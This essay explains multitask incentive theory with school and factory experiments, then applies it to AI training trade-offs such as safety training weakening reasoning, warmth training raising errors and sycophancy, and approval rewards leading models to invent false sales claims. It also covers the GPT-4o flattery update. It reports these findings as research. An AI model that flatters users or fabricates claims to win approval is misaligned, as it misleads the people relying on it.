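Solving the two equations gives *t*₁ = (*p* − 0.5)/0.75 and *t*₂ = (1 − 0.5*p*)/0.75. When pay is 1, the teacher puts 0.67 units of effort into each task. Raising pay to 1.5 doubles the effort on tested skills to 1.33 and halves the effort on the rest to 0.33. At a pay of 2, the teacher puts no effort into untested skills.

After the first increase, the teacher's total effort rises from 1.33 to 1.67, but the teacher neglects part of the job. Although the total is not fixed as it was in Armstrong's model, the conflict is still a kind of budget competition, because effort on tested skills harms the others only by making it harder to spare effort for them.

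The result depends on teachers having some motive to teach curiosity without being paid for it. If they had none, a bonus for test scores couldn't take effort away from teaching curiosity. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that theories with only one task could ignore such motives, because the effort people would make anyway did not change the best contract.

### When paying for one task helps another

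Tasks can also support each other. A teacher who explains fractions well may find it easier to get a class interested in puzzles. In the model, this changes the sign of the product term in the cost of effort. The table compares three cases. Each pair lists effort on tested skills first.

| Product term in the cost | Efforts when pay is 1 | Efforts when pay is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5*t*₁*t*₂ (tasks compete) | 0.67 and 0.67 | 1.33 and 0.33 |
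| None | 1 and 1 | 1.5 and 1 |
| −0.5*t*₁*t*₂ (tasks support each other) | 2 and 2 | 2.67 and 2.33 |

The same raise halves effort on the unpaid task in one case and increases it by a sixth in another. An employer who knows only that a task is unpaid therefore cannot tell whether a bonus for another task will reduce effort on the unpaid one.

The sign also determines how much the employer should pay. Let *v*₁ and *v*₂ be the worth of a unit of each task to the employer. Holmstrom and Milgrom derive a general formula for the best rate of pay, which for this cost of effort becomes

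*p* = (*v*₁ − 0.5*v*₂) / (1 + 0.75*r*σ²)

Here σ² is the random error in the measure of performance and *r* is how strongly the worker dislikes a risky income. A noisy test makes a teacher's pay depend partly on luck, so the bonus should be smaller. The formula applies as long as the teacher puts some effort into both tasks.

Suppose the test is perfectly accurate and a unit of tested skills is worth 2. The school should pay 1.5 per unit if the untested skills are worth 1, and only 1 if they are worth 2. It should pay less than 2 because the bonus draws effort away from the untested skills, which the school wants but can't measure. When the tasks support each other, the minus sign in the numerator becomes a plus. The school should then pay 2.5 if the untested skills are worth 1, which is more than the tested skills are worth by themselves.

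### Fixed wages and separate jobs

An employer sometimes does best to pay no bonus. Suppose a builder is happy to work eight hours a day for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how the time is divided. A homeowner can ask for six hours of careful work and two hours spent keeping the project on schedule, and the builder has no reason to refuse. If the homeowner adds a bonus for finishing on time, only time spent on the schedule earns extra money, so the builder spends all eight hours on it, however small the bonus.

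Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if a job done without any care is worthless, the best contract of this kind includes no bonus, even if the builder doesn't mind risk. The proof depends on the builder seeing no difference between an hour of one task and an hour of another. When the tasks compete less, as in the teacher's case, a small bonus has only a small effect.

An employer can also keep a task from being neglected by dividing the work differently. If one teacher takes over the tested skills and another teaches the rest, a bonus for the first teacher doesn't draw effort away from the second teacher's work. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that employers should group the easily measured tasks into one job and the others into another, with stronger incentives in the first job.

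Splitting a job this way helps distinguish competition for a shared budget from a direct effect of one good on the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention factory workers who are paid by the piece and take too little care of their machines. If maintenance suffers because the workers are too busy, a separate mechanic solves the problem. If making each extra piece wears down the machine, the damage continues no matter who does the maintenance.

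The theory fits some contracts that would otherwise be puzzling. At the time, McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the rest. The franchisees kept at least 90% of each extra dollar of sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants usually got no explicit bonus for sales or profits. Franchisees also had a stake in the long-term value of their restaurants, so they had less reason to neglect it for quick sales. But the chains did not assign restaurants to the two kinds of contract at random, so other differences might explain the pattern.

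### Mathematics and reading in Houston

A school experiment in Houston, Texas, tested the theory by paying pupils for work in one subject. Fryer, Devi and Holden (2012), in *Vertical versus Horizontal Incentives in Education*, sorted 50 low-performing primary schools into pairs with similar past test scores and randomly chose one from each pair. In the 2010–11 school year, fifth-grade pupils at the 25 chosen schools received $2 for each mathematics objective they mastered in a computer program. Their parents received another $2 per objective and $20 for each meeting with a teacher. Teachers received $6 per meeting and were eligible for bonuses of up to $10,100 for their pupils' test results. The other 25 schools got the same program without the payments.

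The payments strongly affected what they rewarded. Pupils at the paid schools mastered 125% more objectives, and their parents attended 87% more meetings. When the experimenters raised the reward to $4 without warning for four weeks, the rate of mastery rose from about 2 objectives a week to 3.5. It reached 5.8 during one week at $6.

Scores on the state test changed much less. In a 2017 revision of the paper, which covers about 3,100 pupils with test scores, mathematics scores rose by 0.081 standard deviations (standard error 0.025) and reading scores fell by 0.077 (standard error 0.027). A pupil at the 50th percentile would move to roughly the 53rd in mathematics and the 47th in reading.

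Even within mathematics, scores rose mainly on what the program taught. They rose by 0.137 on the parts of the test that matched the program well and by a statistically insignificant 0.026 on the rest.

The average hides a large difference between pupils:

| Pupils, by earlier mathematics score | Change in mathematics | Change in reading |
|---|---|---|
| Top fifth | +0.228 (0.082) | +0.023 (0.083) |
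| Bottom fifth | −0.004 (0.049) | −0.165 (0.063) |

The numbers in brackets are standard errors. The weakest pupils did more mathematics exercises, but they did no better on the mathematics test and did worse in reading. The reading gap between the two groups is uncertain, with a p-value of 0.06.

The reading result is less certain than these standard errors suggest. Pupils at the same school share teachers and classmates, so 3,100 pupils in 50 schools provide less information than 3,100 pupils chosen separately, and the standard errors do not account for this. A November 2016 draft, *Vertical versus Horizontal Incentives in Education* (Fryer, Devi and Holden, 2016), put the average effect on reading at only −0.039, with a standard error of 0.027, which is compatible with no effect. It also reported significant losses in science and social studies. Fryer and colleagues acknowledged that they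 had not planned to test whether one subject would displace another, and that some of their results depended on how they treated schools in the calculation. The contrast between strong and weak pupils was more robust.

Surveys give some support to the idea that reading suffered because pupils had less time for it. Parents at the paid schools were 12 percentage points more likely to ask about mathematics more than reading, and their children were 11 points more likely to prefer mathematics. But the experiment did not measure how many hours pupils spent on reading.

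The results after the payments stopped are harder to explain by competition for time. A year later, the weakest pupils at the paid schools were 0.223 standard deviations behind in mathematics and 0.170 behind in reading. Reading lessons missed in fifth grade could explain why reading stayed low. But competition for time can't explain why mathematics fell after holding steady for a year, because rewards were no longer drawing effort away from it.

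Fryer and colleagues suggest that the weaker pupils became discouraged. A child who masters dozens of objectives and still does badly on the test may decide they are no good at mathematics and try less the next year. Children who scored lower on the test than their number of objectives predicted did fall behind later, but those disappointing scores were not randomly assigned. The data also can't show whether pupils had lost faith in their ability or in the value of hard work. The 2016 draft further complicates this explanation by reporting that, two years after the payments ended, the weaker pupils still lagged in reading but not in mathematics.

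If discouragement was the cause, the harm was closer to a direct effect. Working for the reward would have changed how pupils saw themselves, which would hurt their reading even if they had plenty of time for it. An experiment could separate the two explanations by adding a paid hour of mathematics to the school day and leaving reading lessons unchanged. If reading still fell, competition for lesson time could not be the reason.

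### Speed and quality in Chinese factories

The neglected task is easier to measure in factory work, because an inspector can count mistakes. *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment with 126 workers at five firms in Fujian, China, that made clocks, alarms and navigation devices. The workers did simple jobs such as packing clocks or fitting parts. Their managers recorded how much each person produced but checked at most 5% of the products for quality, without noting who had made them.

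After a period of normal work, about half the workers received a letter offering a bonus for every unit above an hourly target. The others received a letter that only encouraged them to work hard. The two groups then swapped conditions. The bonuses came to about 40% of base pay. Inspectors secretly checked every product and recorded who had made it, while the workers believed quality control had not changed.

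Compared with the encouraging letter, the bonus raised hourly output by 16.2% and the defect rate by 72.4%. The loss of quality seems real, but it may be much smaller than 72.4%. Hong and colleagues analysed the logarithm of the defect rate, and because about a quarter of the hours had no defects, they added 0.0000001 to every rate before taking the logarithm. Going from no defects to a rate of 1% then counts as a 100,000-fold increase. They report that changing the added number does not affect the result, but the simple average defect rate rose only from 1.2% to 1.6%, or by a third, with a p-value of 0.06.

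It is unclear whether the firms gained. For a product with one possible mistake, the averages imply that a worker who used to make 100 units an hour, 1.2 of them faulty, would now make 116, with 1.9 faulty. The extra faulty units would cancel the gain in output only if each one cost the firm more than twenty good units are worth. But paying 40% more for 16% more output raises the labour cost of each unit by about a fifth.

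The results depended on how the firms normally paid workers. Workers on a fixed hourly wage raised their output by 29.0%, and their defect rate rose by 97.0%. Workers whose normal pay depended on output raised it by only 3.7%, with no significant change in defects. The published article, *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2018), likewise reports a statistically significant loss of quality only for workers on a fixed wage.

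This doesn't show that speed and quality are compatible for workers on piece rates. They may already have been working about as fast as they could, and have given up some quality before the experiment. The new bonus also changed their output so little that any loss of quality would have been small. Among the fixed-wage workers, each 1% of extra output went with 2.2% more defects. At that rate, a 3.7% increase in output would raise defects by about 8%, which an experiment of this size might miss.

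Defects could have risen because workers gave less attention to quality, or because working faster causes more mistakes even when workers are careful. The encouraging letter helps distinguish these explanations, because it raised output by about 9% over normal work and did not significantly change the defect rate in the regressions. Hong and colleagues infer that nothing in the process makes faster work inevitably worse, which suggests that speed and quality competed for workers' attention.

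The average defect rate rose from 0.9% in normal work to 1.2% after the encouraging letter, a statistically significant difference. But these averages mix jobs with different defect rates and different numbers of hours, so the regressions deserve more weight. Even so, an increase of 9% does not rule out that effort on quantity directly lowers quality at higher speeds. The theory can't be used to decide this, because Hong and colleagues note that it makes the same prediction if there is such a direct effect.

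### Why many studies find no loss

Hong and colleagues found that most earlier studies reported weak trade-offs or none. Performance pay for teachers in Kenya and India, for example, improved the results it rewarded without harming the others. Hong and colleagues suggest that this was often because employers could also see the task that the performance pay didn't reward. A worker who expects to stay with a firm has good reason to keep up quality if the manager can see it, even when the contract doesn't mention it.

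An earlier experiment by two members of the team, Hossain and List, supports this. They offered bonuses for quantity in one of the same factories, but for jobs where managers could observe quality, and workers did not lower quality to produce more. A study of academic referees, which Hong and colleagues also describe, shows the difference between identified and anonymous work within a single task. The *Journal of Public Economics* paid referees to submit their reports on time. They became faster, and the quality of their advice to the editor, who knew their names, did not suffer, but their anonymous reports to authors became slightly shorter.

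In other cases, workers pay for poor quality themselves. At an American car-glass company that switched to piece rates, workers had to replace badly fitted windscreens at their own expense. Productivity rose by 44%, about half of it because individual workers responded to the incentive, according to the economist Edward Lazear, whose study Fryer and colleagues cite. Under such a rule, the employer effectively pays for both speed and quality, so if quality doesn't fall, we learn little about what would happen if only speed counted.

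Rewarding behaviour that helps with several tasks can also prevent losses. While the Houston schools paid for mathematics, 17 schools in Washington, DC paid pupils aged roughly 11 to 14 for attendance, good behaviour, results on short tests, and two further measures that each school chose. Scores rose by 0.15 standard deviations a year in reading and 0.14 in mathematics, each with a standard error of 0.02. Attendance and good behaviour are not specific to either subject, so a pupil who comes to school and pays attention can learn more in both.

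Payments to health centres in Rwanda similarly covered both a range of services and their quality. Fryer and colleagues report that productivity rose by 20% and that care and children's health also improved.

The contrast between Houston and Washington suggests that rewarding something several goods share is safer than rewarding one of the goods. However, the comparison is not controlled, because the two programmes also differed in the pupils' ages, who received the money and much else. The Washington results for the second year and for both years combined also fall just short of statistical significance after adjusting for the grouping of pupils in schools.

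## Trade-offs measured in trained AI models

The factory workers in Fujian made more products and more mistakes when a bonus rewarded only speed. Developers of AI models face a similar problem because training also rewards some qualities and not others. Unlike an employer, a developer can copy a model, train each copy differently and ask every copy the same questions.

A *language model* produces text using billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers first train it on a large amount of text and then *fine-tune* it, adjusting the parameters further using example answers or rewards for answers that score well. All the model's abilities depend on the same parameters, so training for one quality can change others.

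A model has a limited number of parameters, limited training steps and a limited length for each answer. If improving one quality worsens another because both need the same limited resource, a larger model, more training on both qualities or longer answers should reduce the loss. Extra resources should help much less if the rewarded behaviour is itself harmful, as when a model gains approval by agreeing with something false.

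### Safety training that weakens reasoning

Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before they answer. In *Safety Tax* (2025), Huang, Hu and colleagues tested how training such a model to refuse harmful requests affects its reasoning. They fine-tuned s1.1-32B, which has about 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe answers. One dataset, DirectRefusal, included a short, fixed line of thought before each refusal, while the other, SafeChain, included much longer thinking.

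The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics and science tests, and the share of 1,000 harmful questions that received a harmful answer.

| Model | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B, before any reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B, the same model after reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

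No row is better than another on both measures, so the four models could all lie on a frontier. The three versions of s1.1-32B follow the outward bow that diminishing returns produce. Each percentage-point drop in harmful answers comes with a loss of 0.24 points of reasoning between the untreated model and the SafeChain version, and 0.79 points between the SafeChain and DirectRefusal versions.

One result from Huang and colleagues doesn't fit their conclusion that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. When they trained another model, LIMO32B, on SafeChain, its accuracy on a science test fell from 49.5% to 41.4%, while its share of harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%. The model got worse at reasoning without becoming safer, so it ended up inside the frontier, and the training must have done some damage that safety did not require.

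*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) supports this explanation. Huang and colleagues had let training change every parameter. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the original parameters and trains a small correction to them. For a table of 5,000 by 5,000 parameters, the simplest correction is the product of one column of 5,000 numbers and one row of 5,000, so training sets 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million. With LoRA, refusal training made models about as safe as it did when it could change every parameter, and their reasoning stayed close to its original level. This held for several model sizes and four reasoning tests, and the simplest correction was enough.

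Allowing fewer parameters to change nearly removed the conflict between safety and reasoning. If the two had been competing for parameters, this restriction should have made the conflict worse. The paper's explanation is that refusing is a simple change, while reasoning depends on many parameters that full training disturbs for no benefit. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) likewise proposes LoRA as a safety patch that preserves performance, although it did not test reasoning models.

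Better-matched training data may also help. SafeChain's examples came from a DeepSeek model, and when Huang and colleagues trained a related model, DeepSeek32B, on them, its science score fell by only one point. But its share of harmful answers also fell less, from 50.7% to 42.1%. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) pursues the idea of matching the data to the model. It also describes a method that, during safety training, freezes the parameters most important for reasoning.

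The length of the model's thinking is another possible cause. A model trained on DirectRefusal's short thoughts might also think too briefly about mathematics, in which case safety and reasoning would be competing for computation. Comparing the number of words it writes on mathematics problems before and after training would test this. An earlier study covered in the same paper is evidence against this explanation, because it found a better balance between safety and reasoning when the safety examples had shorter reasoning.

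*SAVeR²* (2026) defines the safety tax as the drop in a model's reasoning performance from before safety training to after it. This definition attributes the whole drop to safety. A model might lose just as much from the same amount of training on harmless text, and only a control group can rule that out.

### Warmth and accuracy

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) included a control of this kind in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They collected 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had a language model rewrite the replies to be warmer without changing their content. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations, ranging from Llama-8b, with 8 billion parameters, to OpenAI's GPT-4o, and tested the models on questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

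The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by an average of 7.4 percentage points, ranging from 4.9 in trivia to 8.6 in medicine. An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), includes a warm model's answer to whether vegetarian food from shops commonly contains hidden meat. The model said how glad it was to get the question, then replied that many such products can contain it.

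As a control, the team rewrote the same conversations in a cold, direct style and trained three of the models on them. Depending on the condition, these models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. Training on these conversations therefore did not by itself cause the loss of accuracy, at least in those three models, the smallest of which had 32 billion parameters.

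Competition for space in the answer explains little of the loss. Warm replies averaged 734 characters, compared with 877 for the original models, but adjusting for length only reduces the effect from 7.4 points to 7.0. A general shortage of capacity is also unlikely to explain the loss in the larger models, because they did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. Llama-8b was the exception, losing 8.6 points on the knowledge test.

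A direct effect fits the results better. The gap between warm and original models grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief and to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. Correcting someone who is upset can seem cold, so a model trained to sound warm has to depart from its training to be accurate. Flattery can't be the only cause, because warm models also made more mistakes on plain trivia questions. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warm language and a reluctance to contradict people often appear together in human writing, so training a model to produce more of one also increases the other.

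In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) disagree about the cause. They trained three small models on three versions of 15,870 conversations from the same source: one with the original replies, one with warm replies and one with a tone that varied with the subject. For the first two versions, the table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the trivia, misconception and medical tests.

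| Model | Trained on original replies | Trained on warm replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −4.3 | −6.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | −5.7 | −6.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | −9.0 | −5.3 |

Training on ordinary replies lowered accuracy by 6.3 points on average, slightly more than the 5.9 points for warm replies. Shi and colleagues attribute most of the loss to a mismatch between the long chats used for training and the short factual questions in the tests. A model trained on the chats loses some of its ability to answer such questions.

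Both teams could be right about their own models. Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations, and all of their models were small. The other team did not train a cold version of any model that small, and its one 8-billion-parameter model was also the one that lost general knowledge. Unlike the other team, Shi and colleagues tested misconceptions and medicine with multiple-choice questions, which leave little room for tone to affect the answer. On trivia, where both teams asked open questions, warm replies did more damage than ordinary ones in two of Shi and colleagues' three models.

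Their follow-up experiment also suggests that warmth does some harm. They built a smaller dataset of 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions and wrote two sets of answers. One set was always warm, while the other matched its tone to the subject, being direct for mathematics, firm where a user might want flattery, and warm for emotional support. The warm version of Llama lost only 1 point in mathematics after training on this data, compared with 14 after training on ordinary chats.

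But on a test of whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure, the warm versions of the three models scored 15, 29 and 7 points lower than the versions with a varied tone. The test has only 125 questions, so the smallest gap may be due to chance, and the firm examples may explain part of the other two. Even so, these results don't support the conclusion that warmth isn't to blame for dishonesty, which the paper's title might suggest.

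### Rewards for pleasing an audience

The warmth experiments trained models on examples and did not reward them for pleasing anyone. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts about news stories. A third model played 20 people, who compared two messages at a time and chose the one they preferred. El and Zou fine-tuned each model on its winning messages and, in a second version called text feedback, also on the audience's comments.

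The table shows the results for text feedback. A trained model that did only as well as the original would win 50% of the direct contests between them. Another language model judged whether each message was false or misleading.

| Task | Model | Contests won against the original | False or misleading messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
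| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% → 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% |

The abstract makes the harm look larger and more consistent than the detailed results do. The 188.6% rise in disinformation it reports on social media is an increase from 1.66% to 4.79% in Qwen's posts. Its election figures combine Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increase in disinformation. The sales results are especially weak. If each of the 1,024 test products got one pitch, misleading pitches rose from about 9 to 13 for Qwen and from about 23 to 27 for Llama.

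Where the harm is clearer, it looks like a direct effect of the training. In one example, a trained model falsely claimed that a watch case was made of silicone. The simulated customers saw only the pitches, not the product description, so they couldn't tell that the claim was false. The false claim was itself the harm, and it also made the pitch more appealing. The same reward wouldn't discourage a larger model from inventing details, and the larger model might invent them more convincingly.

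However, Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate. Its original posts contained disinformation nearly five times as often as Qwen's, so an audience may not always prefer the false version. In sales, the share of Qwen's pitches that were misleading rose from 0.91% to 1.43% after it was trained only on winning messages, although it won no more contests. The increase looks more like a side effect of fine-tuning than a trade-off for greater success. El and Zou compared the trained models only with the originals. A control group trained on randomly chosen messages would have helped to separate the two explanations.

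Human readers also found Llama's sales pitches more appealing after training, preferring the trained version to the earlier one in 520 of 925 comparisons.

A similar problem reached the public in April 2025, when an OpenAI update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout finished. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI's first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

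A modest change in the reward weights can switch training from discouraging flattery to encouraging it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a flattering reply scores 1 point lower than an honest one on the main reward and 2 points higher on user ratings. If the main reward has a weight of 0.8 and the ratings 0.2, flattery changes the total by −0.8 + 0.4 = −0.4, so training discourages it. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the change is −0.6 + 0.8 = +0.2, so training encourages it.

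Giving one reward a larger share of the total weight leaves less for the others. But this split only determines how much the model flatters. The flattery itself makes the answers less accurate, so more training with the same reward weights would not help.

### Adding resources

The effect of model size seems to depend on the kind of loss. Warmth training reduced accuracy in all five models that Ibrahim and colleagues tested, including GPT-4o, so using a larger model did not remove the conflict.

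Other evidence suggests that small models do run short of capacity. *Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) compares models of increasing size in the same family and divides the change in one ability by the change in another. For example, if the next larger model scores 5 points higher on reasoning and 2 points lower on truthfulness, the ratio is −0.4. The paper reports that the ratio is negative below a critical size and positive above it, where reasoning and truthfulness improve together. *aiXamine* (2026) compares sizes within the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families and also infers that a model needs a minimum size to learn complex safety behaviour.

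These comparisons are between finished models, so they don't show what would happen if developers trained one model harder for reasoning. The ratio is also unreliable when the ability in its denominator has barely changed. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) adds that most research on how such effects change with scale covers only two to five model sizes or mixes unrelated model families, and that different papers define safety differently.

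More data helps only if it is the right kind. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, 4,803 examples similar to the test questions did much less damage than 15,870 ordinary chats.

Changing fewer parameters, as LoRA does, can protect abilities that training doesn't need to change, but it can't help much when the examples or the reward directly reinforce the harmful behaviour. LoRA protected reasoning during safety training. Ibrahim and colleagues used it for four of their five warm models, yet the warm models still became less accurate. El and Zou used it for both of their models, and most of their results still showed more false or misleading messages.

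### Raising both qualities at once

In such cases, developers have to change what they train for. Shi and colleagues did this by matching the tone to the subject. Llama's share of safe answers rose from 81% to 89%, and its share of answers that resisted flattery rose from 3.7% to 9.6%, so it still flattered users in about nine out of ten tests. Its score for writing computer code fell from 43% to 32%, apparently because of the same training, although the always-warm version had improved to 50%.

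*Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) combined warmth training with a less agreeable persona. The resulting models were warmer and safer than the originals, with a modest loss of general knowledge. The paper explains the result geometrically. A model's internal state is a long list of numbers, and "warmer" and "more compliant" are directions in the space of such lists. If the angle between the two directions is θ, moving the state a distance *d* towards warmth also moves it *d* × cos θ towards compliance. Here, cos θ corresponds to *a*, the damage per unit of energy in the strip-mine model.

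Making the directions closer to perpendicular should therefore allow warmth without compliance, but the measurements only partly support this. The combined training brought the directions closer to perpendicular than ordinary warmth training did in three of the four models tested. But ordinary warmth training also brought them closer to perpendicular than they were in the original models, and it still made the models less safe.

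Another approach is to reward several qualities during the same training run. To improve safety without reducing general ability, *SAVeR²* first fine-tunes a model to reason about safety, then trains it on moderately difficult examples using several rewards that a program can check. Researchers have also tried *model merging*, which combines the parameters of different versions of a model. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that merging was the best of several remedies for the loss of abilities caused by training on human preferences, but that a slight loss remained.

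Instructions take less effort than training and sometimes reduce the trade-off. When Shi and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to be warm in every reply, its trivia score fell from 73.2% to 62.0%. Telling it to be warm only about emotional matters gave the best trivia score of any instruction they tried and kept its mathematics score within about a point of the original. Even with the best instruction, the model still flattered users 89% of the time.

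A model may fail to balance several goals even when its instructions name them all. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave language models tasks based on biology and economics that required balancing several goals. They reported failures like those of a runaway optimiser, an agent that keeps maximising something without limit. Because they did not train the models, their results can't show whether rewarding one goal lowers another.

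### Why safe models are often capable ones

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* cites research finding that many safety scores rise with capability. This can happen alongside the losses within single training runs, just as the best-fed fish can have both the largest bodies and the most eggs, even though each fish must divide its food between growth and eggs.

A company with more computing power, better data and more staff can improve both reasoning and safety. Some safety tests also depend on ability, such as those that require a model to give the correct answer instead of a common misconception. Within one training run, however, the starting model and the data are fixed, so the developer mostly chooses what to favour.

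Reasoning ability can be associated with greater safety when finished models are compared, even though reasoning training can make a model less safe. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) tested 32 models and found that the three safest were all reasoning models, which it attributes to their ability to reason and reflect on their own answers. But in Huang and colleagues' experiment, reasoning training raised the share of harmful answers from 16.7% to 60.4%. The companies behind the three safest models may have followed reasoning training with more or better safety training, and a ranking of finished models can't separate the effects of the two kinds of training. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* also warns that later training can systematically weaken safety.

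Comparing models built on the same base comes closer to holding the budget fixed. *aiXamine* finds that such models can differ dramatically in safety and usefulness, often more than models from different developers do. It concludes that the priorities developers set in later training matter more than scale. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* describes a study of 34 models on a radiology safety test in which safety and accuracy diverged, mainly because of differences in how the models were set up for use.

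### Qualities that nobody measured

A developer who ran only standard tests would have missed most of the harm from warmth training. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the original models, and four of the five scored about the same as before on knowledge and mathematics.

Experiments that find a trade-off have the same limitation, because each measures only a few qualities. A model that refused every question would score a perfect 0% on Huang and colleagues' measure of harm, so that measure doesn't capture how many harmless questions a model refuses. Shi and colleagues found the loss in coding because they used 11 tests. If they had used only the safety and flattery tests, Llama's varied-tone training would have looked like a clear success.

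Qualities such as warmth and empathy can be hard to measure well. To track warmth during training, Ibrahim and colleagues used an automatic score based on how likely a text was to be written by a friend rather than a stranger. Shi and colleagues had people rate individual replies for empathy, then used the ratings to determine which of two replies to the same question was more empathetic. The automatic score was higher for that reply only 31% of the time, worse than guessing. Warmth and empathy differ, and Ibrahim and colleagues also had people confirm that the trained models seemed warmer. But a developer who rewarded the automatic score directly could get models that score well without seeming more caring.

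Before OpenAI released its GPT-4o update, automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. A few expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for flattery and released the update based on the good results. It has since promised to add such a test, and to let testers' doubts block a release even when the measurements look good.
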